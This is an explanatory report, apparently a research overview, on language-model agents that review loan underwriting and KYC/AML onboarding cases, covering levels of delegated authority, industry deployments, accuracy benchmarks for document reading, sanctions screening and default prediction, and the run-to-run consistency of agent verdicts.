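# Language-model agents as risk reviewers in lending and customer onboarding: reliability, human review and audit records

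## What does a risk reviewer do, and what can a language-model agent take over?

A risk reviewer is the person or system in a bank, lender or payment firm that examines an application or a warning and recommends or makes a decision. Much of the work is either underwriting or onboarding. Underwriting means judging whether to lend to an applicant, and on what terms. Onboarding means accepting a new customer, which involves establishing who the customer is, who owns the business, and whether anyone behind it is under sanctions or may be laundering money. Bankers call the identity checks "know your customer" (KYC) and the wider effort against laundering "anti-money-laundering" (AML).

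For decades people have done both jobs with the help of statistical scores and fixed rules. In 2025 and 2026 banks began trying language-model agents for this work. An agent here is a language model (such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models) that works through a case in several steps, using tools and data sources.

### One bakery, two files

In an invented example, a two-year-old bakery company with two owners asks a bank for a three-year loan of $100,000 at 10% interest and a business account to receive the money.

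The loan file holds an application form, tax returns, the company's accounts, a year of bank statements, the lease on the shop, a list of existing debts and a paragraph on what the money is for. The underwriter pulls credit reports on the company and its owners, compares the accounts with the bank statements, and works out whether the bakery earns enough to repay the loan. A common measure is debt service coverage, the yearly cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due. The accounts show $62,000 available. An earlier equipment loan costs $12,000 a year and the new loan would add about $38,700, so coverage is 62,000 / 50,700, or 1.22. The bank's policy requires 1.25, so the bakery fails. But the $62,000 is what remains after a $4,000 bill for flood damage, which should not recur. If the underwriter reads the invoice, believes it and adds the $4,000 back, coverage rises to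 1.30 and the bakery passes.

Who decides a loan application depends mostly on the size of the loan and how clear the case is. Software can decide small, clear applications. Underwriters decide the rest, up to the amount they are authorized to approve, and a senior officer or a committee decides anything larger.

The account file also contains a certificate of incorporation, a declaration of who owns and controls the company, the owners' identity documents, and a description of the business the bank should expect, including how much of it is in cash. The reviewer finds the company in the public register, verifies the documents and traces the ownership to real people. The reviewer then checks names against sanctions lists and lists of politically exposed persons (holders of public office and their close relatives, who carry a higher risk of bribery). Suppose one of the bakers has the same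 surname and almost the same first name as somebody on a sanctions list. The screening software raises an alert, which a reviewer must close or escalate. The dates of birth are twenty years apart, so the reviewer closes the alert and writes down why. An analyst can usually accept a low-risk company like this one, while a compliance officer decides on the risky ones.

Alerts continue after the account opens. Monitoring software flags unusual activity, such as a bakery depositing far more cash than it could take from its customers. An analyst reviews each alert and sends those with no innocent explanation to an investigator, who decides whether to report the customer to the authorities.

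Both decisions can go wrong in both directions, and the costs are very unequal. If the bakery stops paying after a year, it still owes about $70,000; if the bank recovers half, it loses $35,000. If the bank refuses a bakery that would have repaid, it gives up perhaps $5,000 of profit. On those made-up but not outlandish figures the bank breaks even at the default probability *p* where

35,000 × *p* = 5,000 × (1 − *p*),

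which gives *p* = 12.5%. Below that, lending pays. The sum leaves out the baker, for whom a wrongful refusal may mean dearer credit or no second oven. It also hides a difference in what the bank can learn. A bad loan turns up in the books, whereas a good applicant wrongly refused leaves no trace there, because there is no loan to watch.

This kind of calculation is harder for onboarding mistakes. A money launderer can pay fees and never default. The consequences come later and include fines, an order to re-examine thousands of old accounts, and harm to the victims of the crime that produced the money. None of these scales with the size of the account. If the bank turns away an honest baker, it loses modest fees, while the baker loses the means to take card payments or pay staff. A reviewer who counts only the bank's losses therefore has a strong reason to refuse applicants when in doubt.

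### What machines already did

Banks automated parts of this work long before language models. A scorecard is a formula that a lender fits to past loans whose outcomes it knows. It usually takes the form of a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of default are a weighted sum of facts about the applicant, such as years in business, missed payments and the share of available credit in use. The lender converts this sum into points and compares the total with a cut-off. Banks also apply fixed rules alongside the score, such as sending any company under three years old to a human reviewer or raising an alert on cash deposits above a set amount. Name-matching software scores how alike two names are, for instance by counting the letters that must change to turn one into the other, and raises an alert when the similarity score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disguised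 names but also flags more innocent customers.

All of these need structured data, so people had to read the documents themselves. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk*, a textbook chapter on consumer lending, states that roughly two-thirds of the information an experienced underwriter uses is unstructured. The chapter cites no source for that number, so it is best read as a practitioner's impression, but the flood invoice is an example of the kind of information it describes. On the AML side, FIS (2026), which supplies banks with core software, states that investigators spend most of their time assembling evidence by hand from systems that do not connect. FIS sells a product to fix this problem, but the complaint is a long-standing one.

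The textbook chapter says a language model should not replace the scorecard. A scorecard estimates the probability of default from data on whether past borrowers repaid. A language model's probabilities are for which piece of text comes next, so a lender would have to calibrate them against real defaults before using them to measure credit risk, as with any other score. The chapter gives the model supporting tasks instead: extracting facts from free text for the score to use, answering staff questions about lending policy with citations, and wording the scoring system's reasons for a refusal in a letter to the applicant.

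An agent also fetches evidence and writes a recommendation. Given the bakery's loan file, it could read the accounts, notice the flood bill, look for the matching payment in the bank statements, compute coverage with and without the bill, and write a two-page memo that recommends approval and flags how much the recommendation depends on one invoice. Given the account file, it could look up the register, compare the dates of birth, and draft the note that closes the name alert. The scorecard still runs, and the agent uses it as one more source.

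### How an agent is put together

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) divides an agentic AI system into six components: the language model, the agent, tool calls, orchestration, handoffs and the execution trace.

The language model reads, reasons and writes, and it becomes an agent when software gives it a goal and runs it in a loop. At each turn, the model writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as "fetch the credit report for this company". The software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The tools limit what an agent can do. An agent that can only search the company register, for example, cannot open an account unless it is also given write access to the account system.

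Larger jobs often involve several agents. One might read documents, another compute the cash flow, another search sanctions lists, and a last one write the memo. Orchestration determines which agents act, in what order, and what information each receives. Han calls it a hidden policy layer because rearranging the agents can change the financial decision even when the underlying model stays the same. A bank makes a policy choice when it puts the sanctions search before the credit analysis or shows the memo writer only summaries, even if its policy department is unaware of it.

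In a handoff, one agent's output becomes another's input, so mistakes are passed on too. Suppose the document agent misreads the $4,000 flood bill as $40,000. The cash-flow agent receives the figure without the invoice, adds it back, and gets coverage of 2.0. The memo then describes a borrower who can very comfortably cover the debt payments, even though every step after the first was done correctly. *Agentic AI's generation gap*, a newsletter from Evident, a firm that tracks AI in banking, includes a calculation of how such errors compound. If ten agents work in sequence and each is 85% accurate, the chance that the final result is correct is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. At 98% each, it would be 82%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that no later step catches an earlier one. A well-built chain has checks and should do better, but accuracy still falls as agents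 are added, which is a reason to keep chains short.

The execution trace is the stored record of what the agents requested, what they received and what they passed on. Because the memo only presents a case for the decision, an auditor needs the trace as evidence of how the system reached it. Without the trace, the auditor would have no way to find the extra zero.

### Four levels of delegated authority

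The bank, rather than any of these parts, determines how much the agent may do on its own. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) argues that a bank must consider not only an agent's capabilities but also the limits of delegation, the consequences of error and who can intervene. Han distinguishes four levels. The loan examples below follow Han's, and the account-opening examples adapt Han's entries for AML compliance.

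| Level | Loan | New account |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Fetches credit data and summarises the file; the underwriter forms a view | Gathers register entries and identity documents; the analyst assesses them |
| Recommend | Proposes an amount and a rate; the underwriter decides | Proposes accepting the company or closing the name alert; the analyst decides |
| Act with approval | Issues the offer once the underwriter approves | Opens the account or closes the alert once the analyst approves |
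| Act alone | Approves, refuses or prices the loan | Accepts or refuses the customer, and closes or escalates alerts |

The same model can be used at any of these levels, but according to Han, the burden of proof afterwards changes. If the agent only summarised the bakery's file, the bank can ask the underwriter why they refused the loan, but if the agent itself refused it, the bank has to explain and defend the refusal from whatever records it kept.

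In practice, the level of autonomy depends more on the action than on the agent. A bank might let one agent close name-match alerts alone when the dates of birth are decades apart, make recommendations on closer matches, and only assist when the customer might be refused. These limits would reflect the harm each mistake can do, since wrongly closing an alert and wrongly refusing a customer hurt different people by different amounts. The law also restricts the higher levels of autonomy, with different rules for credit and onboarding.

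Much press coverage uses the word "autonomous" without distinguishing agents that recommend decisions from agents that make them. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026) reported in June that the bank planned to introduce agents later in the year that run for hours without intervention. That describes how long the agents can run, but an agent can work on a credit file all night and still only recommend a decision.

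### Announced systems and working ones

FIS and Anthropic announced their Financial Crimes AI Agent on 4 May 2026. When a case opens, the agent is designed to gather evidence from across the bank's systems, compare the activity with known patterns of laundering, and bring the riskiest cases to an investigator. Gathering evidence is at the assist level, and ranking cases is at the recommend level. FIS's chief executive, Stephanie Ferris, said in the release that banks want "AI that acts, not just assists", but the agent's role is more limited than that suggests. Anthropic's head of financial services, Jonathan Pelosi, promised that "every decision stays with the investigator". The ranking still has some influence, because a case at the bottom of the queue may wait a long time for human review.

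In May the agent was still being developed. Two banks, BMO and Amalgamated Bank, were "in development" with it, and FIS planned general availability for the second half of 2026. In its release, FIS promises to cut investigations from "days to minutes" in one place and from "hours to minutes" in another, which suggests a goal more than a measured result. FIS says it will evaluate the agent on cost per case, low-value manual work and review time, all of which concern effort. It does not list missed launderers or innocent customers placed under suspicion, although elsewhere in the release it promises fewer false positives. Credit decisions and customer onboarding appear only on the roadmap, without dates.

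JPMorgan's plan for onboarding is bolder. According to WatersTechnology's *How banks are utilizing new AI forms in their KYC process*, the bank was building a system in which agents "orchestrate the onboarding of clients", due in production by the end of April 2026. It expected the system to cut a process that takes up to five days to less than a minute. Agents that run the workflow are at least acting with approval. No analyst could read a company's ownership papers in under a minute, so if the target covers the whole process, the agents must be acting alone on the clean cases. This is an inference from the timing. The April date is only a target and does not confirm a launch.

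JPMorgan's executives have described plainer uses as already working. At JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs asset and wealth management, told analysts about a tool that assists staff who must each read more than 50 pages, compare them and ask the right control questions. Its use had grown from 200 people to 3,000. In JPMorganChase's *Future-Ready by Design*, the set of letters to shareholders from spring 2026, the head of the consumer bank, Marianne Lake, called predictive AI mature in credit, operations and fraud, and listed coding, marketing, sales, pricing and personalisation as areas where agent work is growing. Her list does not include underwriting or onboarding, though other divisions may differ. The Asian Banker's *JPMorgan Chase posts $57b profit in 2025* reported about 400 AI projects in the commercial and investment bank, including some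 for KYC and AML. That count does not show how many projects are live or what any of them may decide.

Other banks can now start with ready-made agents. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had released about ten for finance, including ones for credit memos, underwriting and KYC. Each comes with instructions, data connections and helper agents. The buyer adapts it to its own risk policies and approval chains, and so chooses how much authority the agent has. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* reports that Goldman Sachs teamed up with Anthropic earlier in 2026 to automate client vetting and onboarding, again describing a project and its aim.

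Reporters and analysts who follow the sector have been wary of banks' claims about agents for some time. In mid-2025 Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025), in *Why agentic is so hard*, judged that banks were "overpromising and underdelivering" on agents. Finadium's *Evident*, a summary of their brief, added that even banks with agents on the market, such as BNY and Capital One, kept people in the loop at every step. That November a Capgemini executive, Ravi Khokar, estimated in American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI* that 10% of banks or fewer had critical workloads in production with AI. The models have improved a great deal since then, and those figures are dated, but the claims are still hard to check. In October 2026 Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advised treating them with skepticism because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and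 no agreed way to measure the return.

A bank's "use" of a language model can mean many kinds of work. Anthropic says that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 now use Claude. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (November 2026) gives the example of Barclays, which runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude.

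## How accurate are agents at underwriting and onboarding work?

Published accuracy scores for language models on banking work range from below 50% to 99%, largely because the tests cover different tasks. An agent handling the bakery's file would establish facts, such as how much cash the company had available for debt payments, and apply a written policy, such as the minimum coverage of 1.25. It might also predict whether the bakery will default or whether its owners are laundering money. A good score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how well an agent does the others.

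### What counts as a correct answer

An agent's factual answers are the easiest to score, because a tester who knows the file can check, for example, whether the flood bill was $4,000.

When an agent applies a policy, the correct answer is the one the policy requires given the facts, whether or not the loan is later repaid. A bakery with coverage of 1.22 fails a minimum of 1.25 even if it would have repaid in full. Some policies leave room for judgement, for example about which one-off costs an underwriter may add back, and experienced people can then disagree about the right answer.

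Predictions are harder to grade because one outcome is weak evidence. If an agent gives the bakery a 10% chance of default and the bakery defaults, the estimate may still have been sound, so the lender has to check the estimates across many loans. The estimates are calibrated if about 10% of the loans given a 10% chance of default do default. They rank well if the loans that default mostly had higher estimates than the loans that did not.

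A lender's past decisions also affect the outcomes it learns from. It has no repayment record for applicants it refused, and a struggling borrower may have repaid only because the lender reduced the instalments. Let *X* be what the lender knew about a borrower, *Y* whether the borrower defaulted, and *Y*(0) whether the borrower would have defaulted without help. The lender wants the expected value of *Y*(0) given *X*, but a model fitted to all its records estimates the expected value of *Y* given *X*, which is too low wherever help prevented defaults. One remedy is to fit the model only to borrowers who received no help. This works if, among borrowers with the same *X*, the lender's choice of whom to help was unrelated to who would have defaulted without it.

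In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) had 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment, where the same problem arises. When the prompt gave no hint of the problem, the six older models never dealt with it in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks, and the five newer ones, available in September 2026, did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the models got it right 99–100% of the time. A bank that asks an agent to build a default model should expect the same weakness, although the study did not test credit.

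Outcome data for money laundering is usually missing, because a bank that reports a customer may never learn whether its suspicion was right. Tests of onboarding agents therefore mostly measure narrower tasks, such as matching a name to a list.

### Reading a mortgage file

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions that users had put to a working mortgage chatbot, such as which deposits count as large and whether the payroll deposits match the employers named on the application. Four of the nine authors work for Tidalwave, a mortgage technology firm that helped fund the research.

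To protect customers' privacy, the researchers generated artificial bank statements to match patterns they measured in 300 real ones. Each statement covers 60 days, has about 34 transactions on average and comes with a standard loan application form. For each of 47 questions, the researchers wrote a function that edits the documents until a chosen answer is true, for example until a statement contains exactly three "buy now, pay later" payments. Each question has four versions, which makes 188 cases. The answer is a list of transactions in about 57% of cases, a yes or no in 30%, and a list of accounts in most of the rest.

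Because a list can be partly right, the main score is F1. It combines precision, the share of the listed items that belong on the list, with recall, the share of the items belonging there that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If four deposits on a statement are loans and the model lists six deposits, including all four loans, its precision is 4/6, its recall is 4/4, and its F1 is 0.8. Under exact match, a stricter score, the same answer gets zero.

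| Model | F1 | Exact match | F1 after dropping doubtful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9% | 76.8% | 80.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.0% | 60.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.1% | 51.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.2% | 46.5% | 59.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 38.5% | 32.3% | 42.4% |

Most of Gemini's answers got full marks or almost none, so its average of 80.8% does not describe a typical answer. It got 77.1% of the cases exactly right, which means the remaining 22.9% must have averaged an F1 of only about 16%.

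A program that always answered "no" or "none" would get about half of the cases exactly right, because half of the yes-or-no cases have the answer "no" and half of the list cases have nothing to list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did only slightly better, at 51.4%. On yes-or-no questions it scored 36.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the prompt or the answer format caused some of the errors.

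The best models mostly erred by listing too many items. On transaction questions, Gemini included at least one wrong item 36.7% of the time and never left out a right one. Extra items are safer than missing ones if an underwriter checks the list, because a person can remove an extra debt more easily than notice a missing one. If the agent acts alone, the extra debt may count against the applicant.

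The researchers read all 36 of Gemini's wrong answers on transaction questions. In 12, Gemini misclassified a transaction, for example by counting a personal loan as "buy now, pay later". In ten, it failed to match amounts, accepting rent payments that totaled more than the rent stated on the form. Eight reflected gaps in domain knowledge, such as the assumption that every wire transfer is international. In four, Gemini misread a condition in the question, and the other two fit no category.

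The models were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, when they could search the selling guide of Fannie Mae, which sets standards for many US mortgages. Toles and colleagues think this is because the guide is mostly about procedure. For example, it does not settle whether a monthly Venmo payment to a roommate counts as rent.

The test also shows whether errors repeat, because each question-answer pair came in two versions with different documents. Gemini got the second version wrong 76.0% of the time when it had got the first wrong, and 7.1% of the time when it had got the first right, a ratio of 10.7. For the other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. Toles and colleagues conclude that the great majority of errors come from stable false beliefs and few are random slips. The ratio alone does not quite establish that, since a model guessing at random on a hard question would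 also tend to fail both versions. The hand review is better evidence, because a model that assumes all wires are international will make the same mistake in file after file. Either way, the errors are concentrated on particular questions, so a lender can find out in advance which ones to keep away from the agent.

### Dropping the doubtful items

Toles and colleagues also tried a remedy for the overlong lists. The model lists every transaction that might belong, gives its assumptions, and rates its confidence in each item from 1 to 5. Software then deletes every item rated below 5. In the example with six deposits, if the model gave the four loans a 5 and the other two a 3, F1 would rise from 0.8 to 1.

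Gemini's F1 rose from 80.8% to 83.6%, the best result in the study. Six of the seven models improved, although GPT-5.5's gain was small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro got worse because its remaining errors were spread over more questions. The method also reduces recall somewhat. GPT-5.5 left out at least one correct transaction on 7.7% of transaction questions, up from 1.3%. A lender looking for undisclosed debts might prefer a longer list, which it could get by lowering the cut-off.

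The comparison may overstate the method's benefit for two reasons. The researchers chose the cut-off of 5 after trying several on Gemini, and they mention no separate set of cases to confirm the choice. The confidence prompt also told the model to think out loud, while the ordinary prompt told it not to, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

The newest models with published scores date from the first half of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, so the scores probably understate the accuracy of the models a bank could buy now. But the artificial statements are short and reach the model as clean structured data. A real file with a year of scanned statements would be harder.

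### Matching names to sanctions lists

Name matching is the best-measured onboarding task. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve researchers Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared eight language models with conventional name-matching software. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses based on US sanctions lists and paired each with an identical string, an unrelated one, a plausible variant and a deceptively similar non-match, for a total of 2,756 pairs. For "Mellat Insurance Company", the variant was "Mellat Ins. Co." and the non-match was "Mellot Insurance Corp."

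On average, the four larger models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Nova Pro) raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and found 11% more of the true matches. Four smaller models cut false alarms by 80% and found as many matches. The larger models took almost half a second per pair, while the conventional methods processed 400 pairs in about seven milliseconds. Sending only the uncertain pairs to a language model cut the time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. The delay matters for payments but hardly matters when a bank opens an account.

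The test's weak point is its answer key. GPT-4o wrote the close variants and non-matches, and the researchers checked them. But someone hiding a sanctioned insurer might well write "Mellot" on purpose, so a cautious analyst would not clear it on the spelling alone. The test also leaves out personal names and non-Latin scripts.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on real records. Its 755,540 pairs of records come from sanctions lists, registers of politicians, company registries and similar sources. For about two-thirds of the pairs, analysts had decided whether both records describe the same person, company or other entity, and the remaining labels followed automatically from those decisions. On samples of these pairs, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 98.95%, GPT-5.2 Pro 98.75% and Claude Opus 4.5 95.65%, against 91.3% for the rule-based matcher already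 in use. But 77% of the pairs are matches, so answering "match" every time would score an F1 of 87%. Most of the records are also public, and Smith and colleagues cannot rule out that the models saw them in training.

The language models' advantage over the rule-based matcher was that they raised fewer false alarms. The matcher wrongly matched about 62% of the pairs that were different, compared with 4% for GPT-4o, while the two found 99.4% and 99.1% of the true matches, respectively. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the fewest false alarms but missed about 8% of the true matches, and in sanctions work a missed match is worse than a false alarm.

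An F1 of 99% would fall sharply in a bank's alert queue, where true matches are rare. Suppose that one alert in 1,000 is genuine and that GPT-4o's error rates carry over. Out of 100,000 alerts, it would escalate 99 of the 100 genuine ones and about 3,900 of the 99,900 false ones. Recall would still be 99%, but only 2.5% of the escalated alerts would be genuine, and F1 would fall to about 5%. Analysts would still have about 96,000 fewer alerts to review, but one listed person would be let through.

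Names in different scripts remain a weakness. Smith and colleagues found that the language models' errors were concentrated in these names and in small data-entry differences, such as a birth date off by one day. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, on pairs of names, with the question in Marathi. It recognised 35.1% of the same-person pairs when both names were in Latin script and 8.5% when both were in Devanagari. It still rejected almost all the pairs of different people, so its errors would let listed people pass.

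### Closing an alert under a written policy

To close an alert, an analyst must judge similarity and decide whether the evidence is enough under the bank's policy. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested three open models on this task in November, all of which a bank could run on its own computers: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and Gemma 4 31B.

Huyut invented 12,200 customer records, of which 1,200 represented people on the UK or EU sanctions lists, many with altered names or birth dates. The 291-word policy allowed the reviewer to clear a customer only if the birth date conflicted with every date on the list or the name was truly different. It explicitly excluded small date discrepancies and spelling variants as grounds for clearing a customer. For comparison, a simple program applied the date rule exactly and did not assess names.

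The program sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to an investigator, while the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. But the models also cleared some of the listed people. The program missed 1.8% of them, but Huyut traced those misses to 21 customers whose birth dates the data generator had got wrong. Without those customers, the program missed nobody, the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2%, and none of the models passed the safety test that Huyut had fixed in advance. With those customers included, the models had seemed no worse than the program, and all three had passed.

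Each model failed differently. DeepSeek's model treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, contrary to the policy's explicit wording. Gemma treated reordered or mistyped names as different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen's model assessed the evidence correctly but still cleared the customer. All three models are of moderate size and ran with reasoning switched off, so a stronger model might do better. Huyut suggests having a program compare the dates and asking the model only about the name, but this combination has not yet been tested.

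The largest loss came from the screening software, before any case reached a model. The software raised an alert for only 69% of the listed people whose Arabic names appeared in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman, so neither an analyst nor an agent could review the rest. An additional search using a language-based similarity measure raised the share to 74%.

### Ownership and bad press

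To accept the bakery, the bank must also know who owns it, but company names are a poor guide to ownership. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, studied US government suppliers and their parent companies. In 23.5% of the true supplier-parent pairs, such as Blue Aerospace and its owner HEICO, the two names share no distinctive word. The best of five matching methods found only 4.7% of these pairs. In a full search, the software that proposes candidate pairs would leave out 93.2% of them before the matching step.

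Gupta tested string comparison and a small text-similarity model, but no generative language model. A better model alone would not solve the problem, because a person or an agent would still have to fetch the ownership filings that contain the evidence. Official records also disagree, which limits how accurate any method can appear. Two channels of the same US government registry listed substantively different parents for 18.5% of 248 companies.

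Agents can read commercial register filings, but they miss some of the companies named in them. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) reports results for a register in French, German and Italian. Extraction of people reached an F1 between 0.96 and 1.00. For companies other than the main subject of an entry, precision was 0.93 but recall was only 0.65, so the system missed about a third of them, which could include a corporate owner. *Does It Tie Out?* (2025) reports that lawyers in venture-capital deals still reconciled ownership papers by hand at the end of 2025, although these can run to thousands of pages.

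Banks also search the news for signs of crime, which they call adverse-media screening. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves the top ten web results for a name. A language model scores each page on whether it concerns the right person, how negative it is and how risky the activity sounds, then gives an overall risk score from 0 to 1. The researchers tested Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-Mini. Sanctioned people averaged between 0.73 and 0.86, and "clean" names stayed below 0.03.

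That gap is less impressive than it looks because the clean names belonged to prolific computer scientists, whose search results are full of their own papers. An ordinary customer, such as a baker, may share a name with a convicted fraudster. A search for a sanctioned person is also likely to turn up the sanction itself. People on regulators' watchlists, for instance after a fine or a ban, are a more useful test, and their scores averaged only 0.17 to 0.18. Chernakov and colleagues report no precision or recall, and a bank cannot work out from an average how many of these people a given cut-off would catch.

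### Predicting default

In predicting loan default, a language model competes with methods that learn directly from past loans. Besides the scorecard, lenders use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it.

Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *MASCA*, built a team of agents modelled on a credit department, with separate agents to prepare the data, assess risk, assess reward and make the decision. They tested it on 200 cases from German Credit, a public dataset that labels applicants as good or bad risks. The best version, which combined GPT-4o and o3-mini, reached 60% accuracy and an F1 of 73.3%, compared with 45.5% accuracy for GPT-4o working alone.

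Approving every applicant would have been more accurate than using the team of agents, the best version tested. The team's accuracy, precision and recall imply that 132 of the 200 applicants were good risks, so a lender that approved all of them would be right 66% of the time, with an F1 of 79.5%. They also imply that the team approved 168 applicants and caught only 10 of the 68 bad risks. GPT-4o alone caught 47 of the bad risks but rejected two-thirds of the good applicants. (The published table appears to have swapped GPT-4o's precision and recall, since the figures are consistent only when the two are reversed.) Much of the team's improvement over GPT-4o therefore came from approving more applicants in a sample where most were good risks. On a second dataset of 2,690 cases, GPT-4o alone was right 60.5% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 81% of the time.

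Jajoo and colleagues compared their agents with other ways of prompting language models, but not with a scorecard or boosted trees, so their result is no evidence that agents can replace a scorecard. It is also weak evidence about current models, because the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Zhang and Coston cite another reason for caution from criminal justice, where Mallari and colleagues found that generative models generally predicted reoffending less well than traditional ones.

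Language models may add something when the evidence is text. Zhang and Coston also cite research by Lee and colleagues on housing placement, where training a model on summaries of caseworkers' notes could improve its predictions. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 studies and describes hybrids that pair a language model with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. The language model turns documents into indicators of risk, and the trees estimate the likelihood of default. The textbook chapter on consumer lending recommends a similar division of labour.

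Memorisation could distort any test on public credit data. German Credit has been available with its labels since the 1990s, so a model may have been trained on it. The low scores suggest that GPT-4o and o3-mini gained little from any memorisation. If a newer model scored far higher on the same 200 cases, a lender would need to repeat the test on loans whose outcomes became known only after the model's training ended.

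## Does an agent give the same case the same answer twice?

An agent that reviews the bakery's file twice will usually make the same recommendation, but it may take different steps and will rarely write the same memo. In 2026 tests, leading models gave their most common verdict in 94% to more than 99% of runs. Small models and long chains of agents were much less consistent. Even a high rate is weak evidence of quality, because an agent that rejected every application would also be perfectly consistent.

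### Why answers vary

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible token, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the token with the highest score. Another setting, the seed, fixes the random numbers used in the draws.

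Some variation remains at temperature zero. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The research company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), considers changing batch sizes the main reason hosted models vary. If "approve" and "refer" have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which word the model outputs, and the rest of its answer is then based on that word.

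*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a small demonstration that ran one prompt on Qwen3-8B at temperature zero. In a batch of eight copies, the output departed from the original at the 58th token, but in three larger batches it stayed the same. The number format can also change the output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), Du, Khan and colleagues ran small models in two common 16-bit formats on the same hardware, and between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed. Many of those differences could be harmless rewording, but for one model, 19% of the answers to a set of maths problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

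A bank that runs an open model on its own machines can reduce this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) recommends 32-bit arithmetic, and some serving software can make results independent of the batch. These measures usually slow the model down, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. A bank that uses a hosted model generally has to accept the provider's choices.

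The answer can also change for reasons other than the arithmetic. The bank may reword the instructions, list the documents in a different order or add another agent, and the provider may replace the model. Tool results change too, and sometimes the verdict should change with them. If the bakery missed a payment on Monday, a credit report from Tuesday should count against it. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, therefore distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay with frozen data. A controlled replay also needs a rule for lookups that the agent did not make the first time.

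### Measuring agreement and differentiation

Outcome agreement is the share of runs that gave a case's most common verdict, averaged over all cases. Han pairs it with verdict differentiation, which measures how widely the most common verdicts are spread over the available verdicts. In the invented example below, two agents each process four loan applications five times.

| Application | First agent | Share | Second agent | Share |
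|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 4 approve, 1 refer | 0.8 | 5 refer | 1.0 |
| Taxi firm | 5 refuse | 1.0 | 5 refer | 1.0 |
| Florist | 3 refer, 2 refuse | 0.6 | 5 refer | 1.0 |
| Dentist | 5 approve | 1.0 | 5 refer | 1.0 |
| Outcome agreement | | 0.85 | | 1.00 |

The first agent's most common verdicts are approve, refuse, refer and approve, so the shares *q* of the three verdicts are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Verdict differentiation is the entropy of these shares divided by its largest possible value:

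−Σ *q* log₂ *q* / log₂ 3 = 1.5 / 1.585 = 0.95.

The second agent scores 0 because it gives every case the same verdict. It leaves every application for a person to decide, even though it looks better than the first agent on outcome agreement alone.

An agent that chose its verdicts at random would get a high differentiation score, so a high score is not good in itself. If 90% of applicants deserved approval and the rest refusal, a perfect agent would score only about 0.30 on the three-verdict scale. The tester therefore has to compare the score with the spread of the correct verdicts.

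Outcome agreement should also be compared with chance. An agent that chose at random would average 0.69 over five runs with two possible verdicts and 0.56 with three, so a score of 0.75 is poor.

Some studies instead report unanimity, the share of cases on which every run agrees. Khatchadourian shows that unanimity depends strongly on the number of runs. If an agent gives one verdict with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that all runs agree is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Outcome agreement would fall only from 0.91 to 0.90.

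### Settings and hosted models

Han's first two studies used 32 invented cases, eight each from lending, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing. One part of the first study ran Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on a local machine. It ran each case five times, with either a single agent or a chain of ten.

| Settings | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero, seed varied | 1.000 | 1.000 |
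| Temperature not set, seed varied | 0.912 | 0.794 |
| Neither set | 0.831 | 0.744 |

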